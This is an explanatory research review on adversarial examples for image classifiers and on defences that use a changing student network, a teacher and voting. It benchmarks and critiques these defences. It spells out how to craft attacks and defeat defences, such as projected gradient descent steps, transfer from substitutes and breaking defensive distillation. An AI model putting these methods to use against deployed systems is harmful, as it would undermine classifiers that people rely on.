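# Teacher-student and output-voting defences against adversarial attacks: does a constantly adapting student network make attacks harder?

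## What is an adversarial attack, and what are the student and the vote meant to add?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output by altering its input slightly. The altered input is called an *adversarial example*. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the alteration is usually too small for a person to notice. For example, a classifier may label a photograph as guacamole when a person still sees a cat. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, put the number of papers on the subject at more than 3,000, and complained that readers often cannot tell a defence that works from one that only makes the usual attacks fail.

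One family of defences trains a second neural network, the *student*, to imitate the outputs of the first, the *teacher*. The operator keeps changing the student while the system is in use, so that an attacker never faces quite the same system twice. A vote combines the networks' outputs into one answer. Whether this helps depends on how attackers build adversarial examples and what they need to know to do so.

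### Building an adversarial example

Take a classifier with weights $\theta$, and an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that is low when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability and high when it does not. Training changes the weights to lower the loss. An attack leaves the weights alone and changes the input to raise it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

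Here $\delta$ is the change and $\varepsilon$ is the *perturbation budget*, the largest change the attacker may make. The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ measures the biggest change to any single pixel value, so on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets a value of 120 move to anywhere between 112 and 128. (Some papers limit the Euclidean length of $\delta$ instead.) The attacker raises the loss to cause a misclassification, and the attack succeeds when the classifier's top label for $x + \delta$ differs from $y$.

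Nobody can solve this maximisation exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is *projected gradient descent*, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as the strongest attack that works from gradients alone. Athalye, in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, runs a version of it on one photograph of a cat. The network under attack is Inception v3, which sorts images into a thousand categories. Athalye picks a target label, "guacamole", and a budget of 2/255. The procedure then goes like this:

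1. Start from an exact copy of the photograph, which is 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, so about 268,000 numbers.
2. Run the network on it and compute the gradient with respect to the input. For each of those numbers, the gradient gives the direction in which a nudge would make "guacamole" more probable, and how strongly.
3. Move every number a small step in that direction.
4. Clip. Any number that has strayed more than 2/255 from its original value goes back to the edge of the permitted range. This is the projection.
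5. Return to step 2, a hundred times over.

At the tenth round, the loss measured against "guacamole" is 4.19, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.5%. The probability rises to 56% by the twentieth round, 97% by the thirtieth, and more than 99% by the hundredth, yet the picture looks the same as before.

The version that Mądry and colleagues use has no target label. It pushes the loss on the correct label upwards, and it keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient:

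$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the clipping. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues set the budget to 8, the step size to 2 and the number of steps to 7 or 20. A pixel value that moves the same way four times running reaches its limit and stays there. An attack like this needs a few dozen passes through the network at most, next to nothing compared with training one. An attacker who has to run it again because the target has changed loses very little, provided the new weights are to hand.

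### What the attacker knows

Step 2 needs the weights, and attackers differ in what they have in place of them.

In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has the network's current weights and can compute the exact gradient. An attacker with an old copy of the weights can do the same calculation, but the network has changed slightly since then, so the attack may not work. An attacker who knows only the training recipe (the architecture, the algorithm, the defence and the kind of data) can train a *substitute model*, attack that, and rely on *transfer*, which is when an example made for one network also works against another. An attacker who can only send inputs and read the answers has to find out by trial and error how to change an input, often over thousands of queries.

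Ge, Chau and colleagues (2020), in *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, reserve "black-box" for the query-only attacker and call the recipe-only case "translucent-box". Mądry and colleagues also use "black-box" for attacks from a substitute, and this wider sense is more convenient here. Neither paper has a category for the old copy, which is awkward because a constantly changing defence is meant to leave the attacker with one.

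Attacks are somewhat weaker when the attacker doesn't have the target network's weights, and much weaker when the attacker's substitute network was also trained by a different method. Mądry and colleagues tested seven-step attacks on a CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 50.0% when the attack used the network's own gradients, and to 64.2% when it used an independently trained copy. When the copy had been trained only on unaltered images, accuracy was 86.0%. An attack using an old copy of the target would presumably leave accuracy between 50.0% and 64.2%, and nearer to 50% if the target had been retrained only lightly since then, but this is a guess.

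The 64.2% probably also makes the defence look stronger than it is. Ge and colleagues note that an attacker who has the recipe can train many substitutes rather than one, craft examples that fool several at once, and discard those that fail on other substitutes held back for testing. This significantly raised the transfer rate in their experiments.

They also insist that a defence should hold against someone who knows how it works. This is Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which says that a defender should assume the enemy knows the design and rely only on what can be kept secret, such as a key. For a changing student, the design is the training procedure and its schedule, and the secret, if there is one, is the student's current weights.

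In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker studies a particular defence and designs the attack around it, instead of relying on a standard tool. If a component of the defence blocks the gradient, the attacker replaces that component with a smooth approximation. If the defence picks among networks at random, the attacker averages over the picks.

### The standard defence and its score

*Adversarial training* is the defence that every newcomer has to beat. At each training step the trainer attacks the network in its current state and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the resulting examples, which gives a minimisation wrapped around the attacker's maximisation:

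$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

This is expensive, because every step of training now contains an attack of several steps. It does work, up to a point.

The usual measure is *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Any such figure is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on some of the inputs where this one failed.

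A network can survive an attack without being safe, which is why Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack, now the standard test. They had found that plain projected gradient descent can fail unnoticed in two ways. The search gets stuck because its step size is fixed, or the gradient of the usual loss vanishes because the network is extremely confident. In the second case, multiplying all the network's raw scores by a constant can make it look robust without changing any of its decisions.

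AutoAttack runs four attacks. The first two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that ignores the scale of the model's scores. The third looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per image. Each attack runs only on the images that withstood the earlier ones, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein tried AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

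RobustBench, the public leaderboard that grew out of this work, ranks defended models by their AutoAttack score, or by a lower score if anyone has found an attack that does better. Here is where CIFAR-10 stood at a budget of 8/255 in early April 2026:

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top entry (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, second (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
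| Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The best robust accuracy is therefore 73.71%, by a very large network whose training included 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists that network first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) instead calls MeanSparse the most robust, but it uses only the AutoAttack score and leaves out the stronger attack that lowered MeanSparse's accuracy to 73.10%. Either network misclassifies about a fifth of the test images when they are changed by at most 8 parts in 255, in addition to the roughly 6% it gets wrong without any attack. None of the 98 models in Bunzel's survey of this leaderboard dates from after 2024, so either progress has slowed or people have stopped submitting.

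Robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel finds that the 98 models average 87.49%, compared with 99.50% for the best undefended classifier. Some of that gap comes from older or smaller architectures, but the average loss is still 7.59 percentage points when the models are compared with undefended ones of the same or a closely related architecture.

The leaderboard also shows how an adaptive attack can lower a defence's score. One entry adds an extra block to an existing robust network and scores 71.28% under AutoAttack. The score fell to 64.20% when evaluators also attacked the underlying network and used the resulting examples against the full defence. An attacker could try the same method on a student built on a fixed teacher, using examples made against the teacher.

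### Teacher, student and vote

In its simplest form the arrangement has three parts. The teacher $f_T$ has fixed weights. The student $f_S$ has weights $\theta_t$ that depend on the time $t$, because the operator keeps training it, partly or wholly by distillation, that is, by making its output probabilities match the teacher's. A rule $R$ turns their outputs into one answer:

$$\hat{y}_t(x) = R\big(f_T(x),\; f_S(x;\theta_t)\big)$$

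Most real systems have more than one student because two voters who disagree produce a tie, and the output then depends on how $R$ breaks it.

Such systems depend on three separate claims, any of which could be true without the others, though their proponents tend to present the claims as one idea.

The student adds a second network that an attacker has to fool with the same change, still within the budget. If the two networks have different weaknesses, there may be no such change. In tests by Mądry and colleagues, a direct attack lowered their network's accuracy by 37.3 points, and examples made on an independently trained copy lowered it by 23.1. About three-fifths of the damage therefore carried over, even though the attacker had not tried to fool both networks. A student has to resemble the teacher to be accurate but differ from it to be useful as a defence, and it may share more of the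 teacher's weaknesses than that copy did because it learns from the teacher's outputs.

The student is also meant to keep changing, so that an attacker who has its current weights soon has only an old copy. This helps only if examples made on the old weights fail on the new ones and the attacker can't get the new ones quickly. It does nothing against an attacker who can read the weights at any time, because rerunning the attack takes so little compute. It looks more promising against an attacker limited to queries, since the student may change halfway through the 5,000 queries and invalidate what the attacker has learned so far. The teacher does not change, so an attacker needs to obtain its weights only once.

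The vote is meant to limit the effect of one fooled network on the final answer. In *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020) first combined three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks by adding up their raw scores. The combination had a robust accuracy of 51.9%, worse than the best single network (54.86%). On the examples used to attack the sum, two of the networks were still right about two-thirds of the time, while the third was right only 48.8% of the time. A fooled network is often very confident in its wrong answer, so its large scores had pulled the total towards that answer. When they gave each network one vote instead, robust accuracy was 57.4% under the strongest attack they could devise. This is a small but real gain over the best single network, but the networks were fixed and already adversarially trained, so it isn't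 evidence that voting can make weak networks robust.

Standard benchmarks are little help in judging a defence that combines an adapting student with a majority vote. RobustBench excludes models that have zero gradients, give random answers or run an optimisation while they classify, because Croce and colleagues found no standard attack that is reliable against them. A majority vote has no useful gradient. A student that changes between queries can label the same image differently on two occasions, and one that updates itself on each input comes close to optimising while it classifies. A good AutoAttack score would therefore be weak evidence that the defence works, and it has to be tested with attacks designed specifically to break it.

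## Why would a changing model be harder to attack than a fixed one?

Computer security had *moving target defences* well before anyone applied them to neural networks. In 2009 NITRD, the US government's networking research programme, made them one of five themes for a national cybersecurity summit, under the slogan "Attacks only work once if at all". The summit's co-chairs wrote in NITRD's *National Cyber Leap Year Summit 2009 CoChairs Report* (2009) that addresses, software and settings stay the same for long periods, so attackers can study a system at leisure and then reuse the same attack elsewhere. Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense*, trace the idea back to fault-tolerant software of the 1970s that ran several versions of one program.

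Network addresses are the simplest case. *Analysis of network address shuffling as a moving target defense* (Carroll, Crouse and colleagues, 2014) describes an operator who periodically changes them, so that an attacker can't reliably reach a machine at the address noted earlier. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) cites changing addresses as its precedent for changing neural networks.

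The analogy is weaker than it looks because a classifier has far less freedom to change than an address does. An address can be almost any number without affecting how well the machine behind it works. Two students that each label 95% of ordinary photographs correctly must agree on at least 90% of them, and they may well agree on their mistakes too. The summit's co-chairs noted that a system needs "space to move" as well as a mechanism for moving, and that identical copies provide no space because an attack on one works on all.

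*On the Challenges of Effective Movement* (Hobson, Okhravi and colleagues, 2014) turned this into three conditions. Let $D_t$ be the moving part of the system at time $t$ and $S$ the fixed part. $I(A;B)$ is the mutual information between $A$ and $B$, which is zero when knowing $A$ tells you nothing about $B$.

- Coverage: $I(D;S)=0$, and $S$ alone is not enough for a successful attack.
- Unpredictability: $D$ has so many possible states that guessing is hopeless.
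- Timeliness: $I(D_{t_0+T};D_\tau)=0$ for every $\tau \le t_0$, where $t_0$ is the attacker's last look at the system and $T$ is how long the attack takes.

Poor timeliness has been considered the greatest flaw in existing techniques. A student that learns from a fixed teacher has trouble with coverage, since the teacher's outputs shape every version of the student. It can't strictly satisfy timeliness either, because any accurate student resembles the previous one. In practice, the defence depends on how much the attacker's old information still helps.

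### Goodfellow's argument

Goodfellow, who had helped develop adversarial training, made the best-known case for changing models in *A Research Agenda* (2019). He says that the article presents no results.

He starts from the fact that robust accuracy is an average over test images drawn at random. A real attacker has no reason to draw at random, and can find one input that works and send it again and again. In the crudest version, the attacker sends ordinary, unaltered test images until the classifier gets one wrong, then repeats that image. If the classifier's ordinary error rate is $r$, the first mistake takes about $1/r$ tries, so over $m$ queries the error rate becomes

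$$\tilde r = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

Goodfellow's example is a CIFAR-10 classifier that is wrong 2% of the time. An attacker with 10,000 queries uses about 50 to find a mistake and the other 9,950 to exploit it, which makes the error rate about 99.5%. To keep the error rate under this attack to 5%, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of about 1 in 10,000. Goodfellow thinks this is unachievable for many tasks because some inputs are inherently ambiguous. Adversarial training doesn't help here and often slightly reduces ordinary accuracy.

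The argument assumes that the attacker can try many inputs cheaply, can see which ones work, and doesn't much care which one that turns out to be. This fits someone spreading faked political images, who can upload candidates from anonymous accounts until one gets past the detector. It fits much less well when someone walks up to a guarded door in patterned glasses to fool a face recogniser, since each failure risks arrest and the attacker has only one face. (If the attackers can buy the same recogniser and practise at home, the argument applies again.)

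An obvious defence is to randomise the classifier, so that it draws its answer from a fixed set of probabilities for each input. The attacker then needs more queries to find out which inputs are misclassified most often. But if the correct label isn't the most probable answer for some input, the classifier gets that input wrong at least half the time, and the attacker can keep sending it forever. For example, if a defence picks one of five fixed networks at random, an image that fools three of them succeeds 60% of the time, however long the attacker keeps using it. If the attacker wants one particular wrong label, Goodfellow's guaranteed success rate drops from one half to $1/k$ for $k$ classes.

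So the probabilities themselves have to change. Goodfellow illustrates this with a classifier that remembers every input and declines to answer when it sees one twice, so an attacker can exploit each mistake only once. He admits the scheme is impractical, because two people may legitimately submit the same email to a spam filter, and an attacker can add a little noise to get past an exact match. It also fails against someone with a copy of the model, who can collect 10,000 different mistakes offline and use each once.

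I think this example proves less than it seems to, would be a natural reaction, and Goodfellow largely concedes the point.

The memorising classifier responds to the exact input that the attacker reuses. A student retrained on a schedule does not, and may misclassify the same image before and after an update. The argument shows that a patient attacker defeats a fixed model, but not that changing the model prevents this. Goodfellow believes that change is necessary but doubts that it is sufficient. Change might bring no measurable benefit until the system can also refuse doubtful inputs, ask people for correct labels, or limit the number of queries.

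He leaves other problems open. Nobody can verify in advance that a training procedure will keep producing reliable updates, and a bad update can ruin a model. There may also be a limit to how fast a model can change without losing accuracy. He hopes for a defence in a "white fading to black box" setting, where the attacker has a full description of the model at one moment, but that description quickly goes out of date as the model changes.

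### How fast does a stolen copy go stale?

Suppose an attacker copies the weights $\theta_s$ at time $s$, builds adversarial examples on the copy, and strikes after a delay $\Delta$. Of the examples that fooled the copy, the share that still work is

$$\sigma(\Delta) = \Pr\big[f(\tilde x;\theta_{s+\Delta}) \ne y \;\big|\; f(\tilde x;\theta_s) \ne y\big]$$

where $f$ gives the student's label and $\tilde x$ is the adversarial example. With no delay, $\sigma$ is 1. For a network address it falls almost to zero at the first change. For a student, only experiments can tell.

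An attacker who can read the current weights has no delay, and movement then adds nothing. Let $v_t$ be the share of test inputs on which the best attack succeeds against version $t$. If the attacker reruns the attack for each of $n$ versions, the average success rate is

$$\bar v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} v_t$$

This is the same success rate the attacker would get by attacking the $n$ models frozen, one at a time. If attacks on three successive versions succeed 48%, 50% and 55% of the time, the average is 51%. An attacker who can choose when to attack can wait for the third version and get 55%. A changing student can do better against this attacker only if its individual versions are more robust, and that robustness would come from how they were trained rather than from the changes between them.

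If an attack was built against an old copy of the model, the defender has some advantage from moving second. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, point out that adversarial examples normally favour the attacker, because the defender has to commit to a model first. They studied a case where the order is reversed, in which people alter their photographs before posting them, hoping to spoil any face recogniser that trains on them, and can't change the photographs afterwards. Fawkes, a tool released in July 2020 for altering photographs in this way, was ineffective against a recogniser from March 2021. But the later recogniser used a new training method, so this is only weak evidence that a student that retrains in the same way each time would be harder to attack.

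The closest work on an attacker with an old copy is *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024). In its setting, someone steals a model's weights, the owner replaces the model, and the thief attacks the replacement. Ding and colleagues argue that retraining on the same data from a new random start isn't enough, because the new model tends to have much the same weaknesses. They instead add different synthetic, irrelevant data to each version's training set, so that each version learns different irrelevant features.

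Ding and colleagues also consider a thief who has stolen several versions of a model and looks for adversarial examples that work on all of them. This matters for a student that changes often, since a persistent intruder can collect many versions and learn what they have in common. But Ding and colleagues assume that the owner notices each theft, and a student updated on a fixed schedule doesn't depend on that.

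Updates can also introduce new vulnerabilities. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) reports that some adversarial examples that failed against the old model succeed against the new one, even when the update was meant to improve robustness. A sensible attacker would therefore save failed examples and retry them after an update.

Making a stolen copy outdated also gives only limited protection, because the attacker can still train a substitute using the same training method. Judging by Mądry and colleagues' transfer tests, making the stolen weights completely useless would have raised their network's accuracy under attack by only about 14 points.

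### An attack interrupted by renewals

Changing a model can also hinder attackers who can only send queries, by making what they have learned so far out of date. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, by Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, shows that the benefit depends on how the attack works. If an attacker is guessing one of 65,536 possible addresses, finding it takes about 32,768 guesses on average. Changing the address after every guess raises this to 65,536, which only doubles the effort. Change helps much more when the attacker builds up knowledge in steps. In the paper's example, an attacker can find a four-byte key one byte at a time in at most 1,024 probes. Changing the key every 4 probes makes success extremely unlikely, but if it changes only every 50 or 100 probes, a persistent attacker can still succeed.

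A query attack on an image classifier also proceeds in steps, but its progress is a partly altered image, which the attacker keeps when the model changes. In an invented example, an attack progresses steadily and needs 5,000 queries against a fixed student, but the operator renews the student every 1,000 queries. Each renewal preserves some share $\rho$ of the progress made so far.

| Share of progress kept at each renewal | Queries needed |
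|---|---|
| 100% | 5,000 |
| 90% | about 6,780 |
| 85% | about 8,880 |
| 80% or less | the attack never finishes |

Progress just before a renewal can approach $1{,}000/(1-\rho)$ but never reach it, and this limit is 5,000 at the cut-off of $\rho = 0.8$. In general, renewing every $m$ queries stops an attack of length $Q$ when $\rho \le 1 - m/Q$. Renewing every 4,000 queries would therefore stop this 5,000-query attack only if each renewal erased at least 80% of the progress.

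Real attacks vary in length, so some can succeed before the model is renewed. Suppose every renewal destroys all progress, but the attack has an independent 3% chance of succeeding within each 1,000 queries. The chance of at least one success is then $1 - 0.97^5$, or about 14%, after 5,000 queries, and just over 50% after 23,000. The attack is slower and needs more queries, so the defence may be enough if the operator also limits queries.

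When the student is updated, the attacker loses any progress that depends on details of the old student, such as the exact position of a boundary that the altered image has barely crossed. Some progress carries over if the attacker has found a direction of change to the image that also harms the next student. What triggers the update also matters. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) criticises systems such as Morphence that renew their models based on the number of user queries, because attackers can influence the timing.

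### Time to failure

Robust accuracy is an awkward measure for a changing model, because it describes one version under an attack of fixed length. *Ares* (Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring *time to failure*, the number of steps an attacker needs to cause the first misclassification. An operator can compare this number with the time between renewals of the model.

Their first experiments pit an attacker against a pool of CIFAR-10 classifiers. In each round the defender picks a network at random, and the attacker uses its gradient to take one step of projected gradient descent, with a budget of 8/255 and a limit of 20 rounds. These are the averages over successful attacks, from 100 games per pool:

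| Pool | Mean rounds to failure |
|---|---|
| One ResNet-18, ordinary training | 2.28 |
| One ResNet-18, adversarial training | 8.44 |
| Both of the above | 5.66 |
| Three architectures, ordinary training | 4.64 |
| Three architectures, adversarial training | 9.72 |

Adversarial training added about six rounds. Using three adversarially trained networks instead of one added little more than one round, and adding an ordinary network to a robust one weakened the defence, because the ordinary network usually failed first.

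The averages leave out the games that the defender survived, so they are hard to interpret without the share of attacks that never succeeded. A defence that fails in three rounds on one image in a hundred, and never on the rest, would score 3, while one that fails on every image in nine rounds would score 9 and look better. The omission probably matters here, since the adversarially trained ResNet-18 still had 51.59% accuracy after a ten-step attack.

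The networks in these pools also never retrain, so the results are evidence about random switching but provide little about renewal. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that different networks have similar gradients, so a step against one is useful against the next. This explanation would apply to both switching and renewal. They report cosine similarities between 0.83 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. But each comparison uses a single image, and according to the table, the figures compare the accumulated changes to that image. Those changes may share most of their earlier steps, so the gradients themselves could be less alike than the figures suggest.

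## How is a student trained, and does imitating a teacher make it robust?

A student learns by distillation, which Hinton and colleagues developed to compress a large network into one small enough for a phone. The student learns to copy the teacher's probabilities, which give more information than the right answer alone. If the teacher gives a photograph of a cat 88% for "cat" and 12% for "dog", the student also learns that this cat looks somewhat like a dog.

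### The distillation loss

A classifier first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class, and its last layer, the *softmax*, turns these scores into probabilities. Distillation adds a *temperature* $\tau$ to that layer:

$$p_i(x;\tau) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

An ordinary classifier has a temperature of 1. Suppose a teacher gives an image raw scores of 6 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for truck:

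| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |
| 100 | 34.2% | 33.5% | 32.2% |

The order of the classes never changes, but a higher temperature gives the wrong answers more weight in training. The usual loss, in the form that Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *CIARD*, give it, is roughly

$$L = \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p^S(x;1),\,y\big) + \beta\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^T(x;\tau)\,\|\,p^S(x;\tau)\big)$$

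where $p^T$ and $p^S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the correct label $y$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance, and $\tau^2$ compensates for the smaller gradients at high temperatures. No altered image appears anywhere in this loss, so it isn't obvious why it should make the student robust.

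### Defensive distillation and its defeat

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, claimed that it does. Their method, *defensive distillation*, has four steps:

1. Train a teacher at a high temperature.
2. Run it on every training image and record its probabilities at that temperature.
3. Train a student with the same architecture on those probabilities, again at that temperature.
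4. Set the temperature back to 1 and deploy the student.

The student appeared much harder to attack. The success rate of a targeted attack fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The gradients the attack relied on had shrunk by a factor of up to $10^{30}$. Papernot and colleagues took this to mean that the student was smoother, so an attacker would have to change the image more.

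Their own analysis gives a reason to doubt the defence. The loss is lowest when the student's outputs equal the teacher's, and they note that an ideal training procedure would reproduce the teacher exactly. Such a student would be as easy to fool as its teacher, so any benefit has to come from imperfect imitation. Their argument for smoothness is also incomplete, because they showed that raising the temperature shrinks the gradients *for fixed raw scores*, but training at a high temperature changes the raw scores.

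In the three-class example, a network at temperature 100 must produce raw scores of 600, 400 and 0 to give the cat its original 87.9%. When the operator resets the temperature to 1, the gap of 200 between cat and dog gives the dog a probability of about $10^{-87}$. A 32-bit number can't hold anything that small, so the computer rounds both the probability and the gradient to zero. But the cat's lead over the dog hasn't grown in any way that matters, because dividing the scores by 100 gives back 6, 4 and 0.

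Carlini and Wagner (2016) found and exploited more or less this effect in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The average size of the raw scores was 5.8 in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in one distilled at temperature 100. They divided the scores by the temperature before computing gradients and made two other small changes to the old attack. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images, altering 36 pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% of images against a network without the defence, though they admit this comparison is slightly unfair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

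A month later, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they published stronger attacks that succeeded every time against distilled networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Raising the temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST had cut the old attack's success rate from 91% to 0.5%. When they tested a new attack over the same range, temperature had essentially no correlation (−0.05) with how much the attacker had to change the image.

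Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds "almost no value", which slightly understates its effect in their own CIFAR-10 results. In the average case, the largest change to any pixel value needed for a successful attack rose from 0.013 to 0.023, on a scale from 0 to 1. The higher figure is about 6/255, still within the usual budget of 8/255. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, kept failing even after the division by the temperature, as Papernot and McDaniel had reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016). Carlini and Wagner could not explain why, but this matters little because stronger attacks succeed.

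The same paper also broke the defence without using the student's gradients. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples on an undefended MNIST network and kept altering them after the label flipped, until the wrong label led by a wide margin. With a wide enough margin, essentially all of these examples also fooled the distilled network. The margin had to be about twice as large as for transfer between two ordinary networks.

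In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel accepted that attackers could evade the defence and proposed a variant. Distillation at temperature 100 had inflated the raw scores more or less by accident, and AutoAttack now guards against this effect.

### Why copying answers on ordinary images isn't enough

A student can agree with its teacher on every ordinary image and still disagree with it on slightly altered ones. For example, suppose each image has two pixels and the second is always black in the training data. The student's weight on the second pixel never affects its output during training, so the weight stays near its random starting value. An attacker who brightens that pixel can then use this arbitrary weight to change the student's output.

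*Understanding Robustness in Teacher-Student Setting* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this for two-layer networks. If the training data fill only part of the input space, a student neuron can match a teacher neuron within that part, while the rest of its weights can be arbitrarily large without affecting its output on the data. The paper conjectures that this mismatch leads to adversarial examples. Its teacher is an oracle that is right by definition, not a trained network, so the result concerns imitation in principle and doesn't describe any particular defence.

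Some researchers still claim that a student can become robust by training on ordinary images alone. In *Trustworthy Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation*, Ullah, Zaidi and Munir (2026) train four teachers on adversarial examples from four different attacks, then train a student on unaltered images with a weighted mix of the teachers' outputs. They report that the student beats the adversarially trained networks. But they test it only with the same four attacks, all gradient-based, and defensive distillation also looked good until someone tried a different attack. The weighting is also odd, because a teacher counts for more when its raw scores resemble the student's, which rewards agreement with the student rather than correctness. I would want to see an AutoAttack score before accepting the claim.

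### Matching the teacher on altered images

*Adversarially robust distillation* fills the gap by moving the comparison to altered images. The teacher is now a network that has already been through adversarial training. At each step, the trainer attacks the student in its current state to get an altered image $x^*$ within the budget, then updates the student on

$$L = \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p^S(x;1),\,y\big) + \beta\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^T(x;\tau)\,\|\,p^S(x^*;\tau)\big)$$

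This loss differs from the ordinary distillation loss only in that the student's input is $x^*$ instead of $x$. In other versions, the teacher's input is also $x^*$. Either way, the method is adversarial training with a teacher's probabilities replacing some or all of the fixed labels.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, provide the most useful comparison, because they trained every method themselves on the same small network, a ResNet-18. These are their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255:

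| Training method | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.28% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues' method) | 82.50% | 48.04% |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 82.78% | 47.63% |
| Squeeze training, another variant | 83.43% | 50.01% |
| ARD, robust distillation (2020) | 83.29% | 50.01% |
| RSLAD, robust distillation (2021) | 82.98% | 51.49% |
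| AdaAD, robust distillation (2023) | 84.28% | 52.02% |
| PeerAiD, robust distillation (2024) | 82.63% | 50.25% |
| CGARD, their own method (2026) | 82.96% | 52.46% |
| The fixed teacher, a much larger network | 84.75% | 54.33% |

CGARD searches for two altered versions of each image. One makes the student's output differ as much as possible from the teacher's, and the other leaves the teacher at least as confident in the correct label as it was on the original. The student then learns to match the teacher's outputs on both.

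Its lead over standard adversarial training is 4.42 points. However, the teacher was trained with squeeze training, and a ResNet-18 trained the same way without a teacher reaches 50.01%, the same score as the 2020 distillation method. Compared with that network, the best student gains only 2.45 points from having a teacher.

The differences among the distillation methods are even smaller. CGARD beats AdaAD by 0.44 percentage points, or 44 images out of 10,000, and Li and colleagues report only one figure per method, with no spread over repeated runs. That spread could exceed 0.44 points, since a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES scores 47.63% in their results and 49.57% in other researchers' experiments on weight averaging. None of the students matches its teacher's robustness.

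Results at other budgets aren't comparable with these. At 2/255, for example, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack for a teacher and 68.39% for its student. The student's ordinary accuracy is also 9.46 points lower, but unlike the teacher, it has a mathematical guarantee for about 65% of test images that no change within the budget can alter the label.

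### Two teachers, one of them still learning

CIARD, which Lu and colleagues presented at the ICCV conference in 2025, tries to recover some of the accuracy that robust students lose on unaltered images. It uses two teachers, a *clean* one that is accurate but has no defence, and a robust one. The student's loss has three parts:

- On unaltered images, the student matches the clean teacher.
- On altered images, it matches the robust teacher.
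- On altered images that the clean teacher gets wrong, the loss rewards the student for differing from the clean teacher.

The robust teacher also changes. Lu and colleagues noticed that as the student improves, the adversarial examples made to fool the student increasingly fool the robust teacher too, so the teacher's guidance gets worse. They therefore keep this teacher fixed for the first 50 of 300 passes through the training data, then slowly retrain it on the examples aimed at the student.

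The main paper gives no AutoAttack score. Under a 20-step projected gradient descent attack on CIFAR-10, CIARD's ResNet-18 keeps 51.70% accuracy, compared with 45.85% for standard adversarial training, 52.35% for TRADES and 53.94% for the single-teacher method RSLAD. On unaltered images, CIARD reaches 88.87%, against 83.00% for TRADES. Its claim to first place is based on the plain average of the two accuracies, which weights them equally. That weighting may suit a phone app, but not a system likely to be attacked.

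Its query-based test is also weak, because it gives Square Attack only 100 queries per image, while AutoAttack runs the same attack with up to 5,000. The student keeps 80.03% accuracy at 100 queries.

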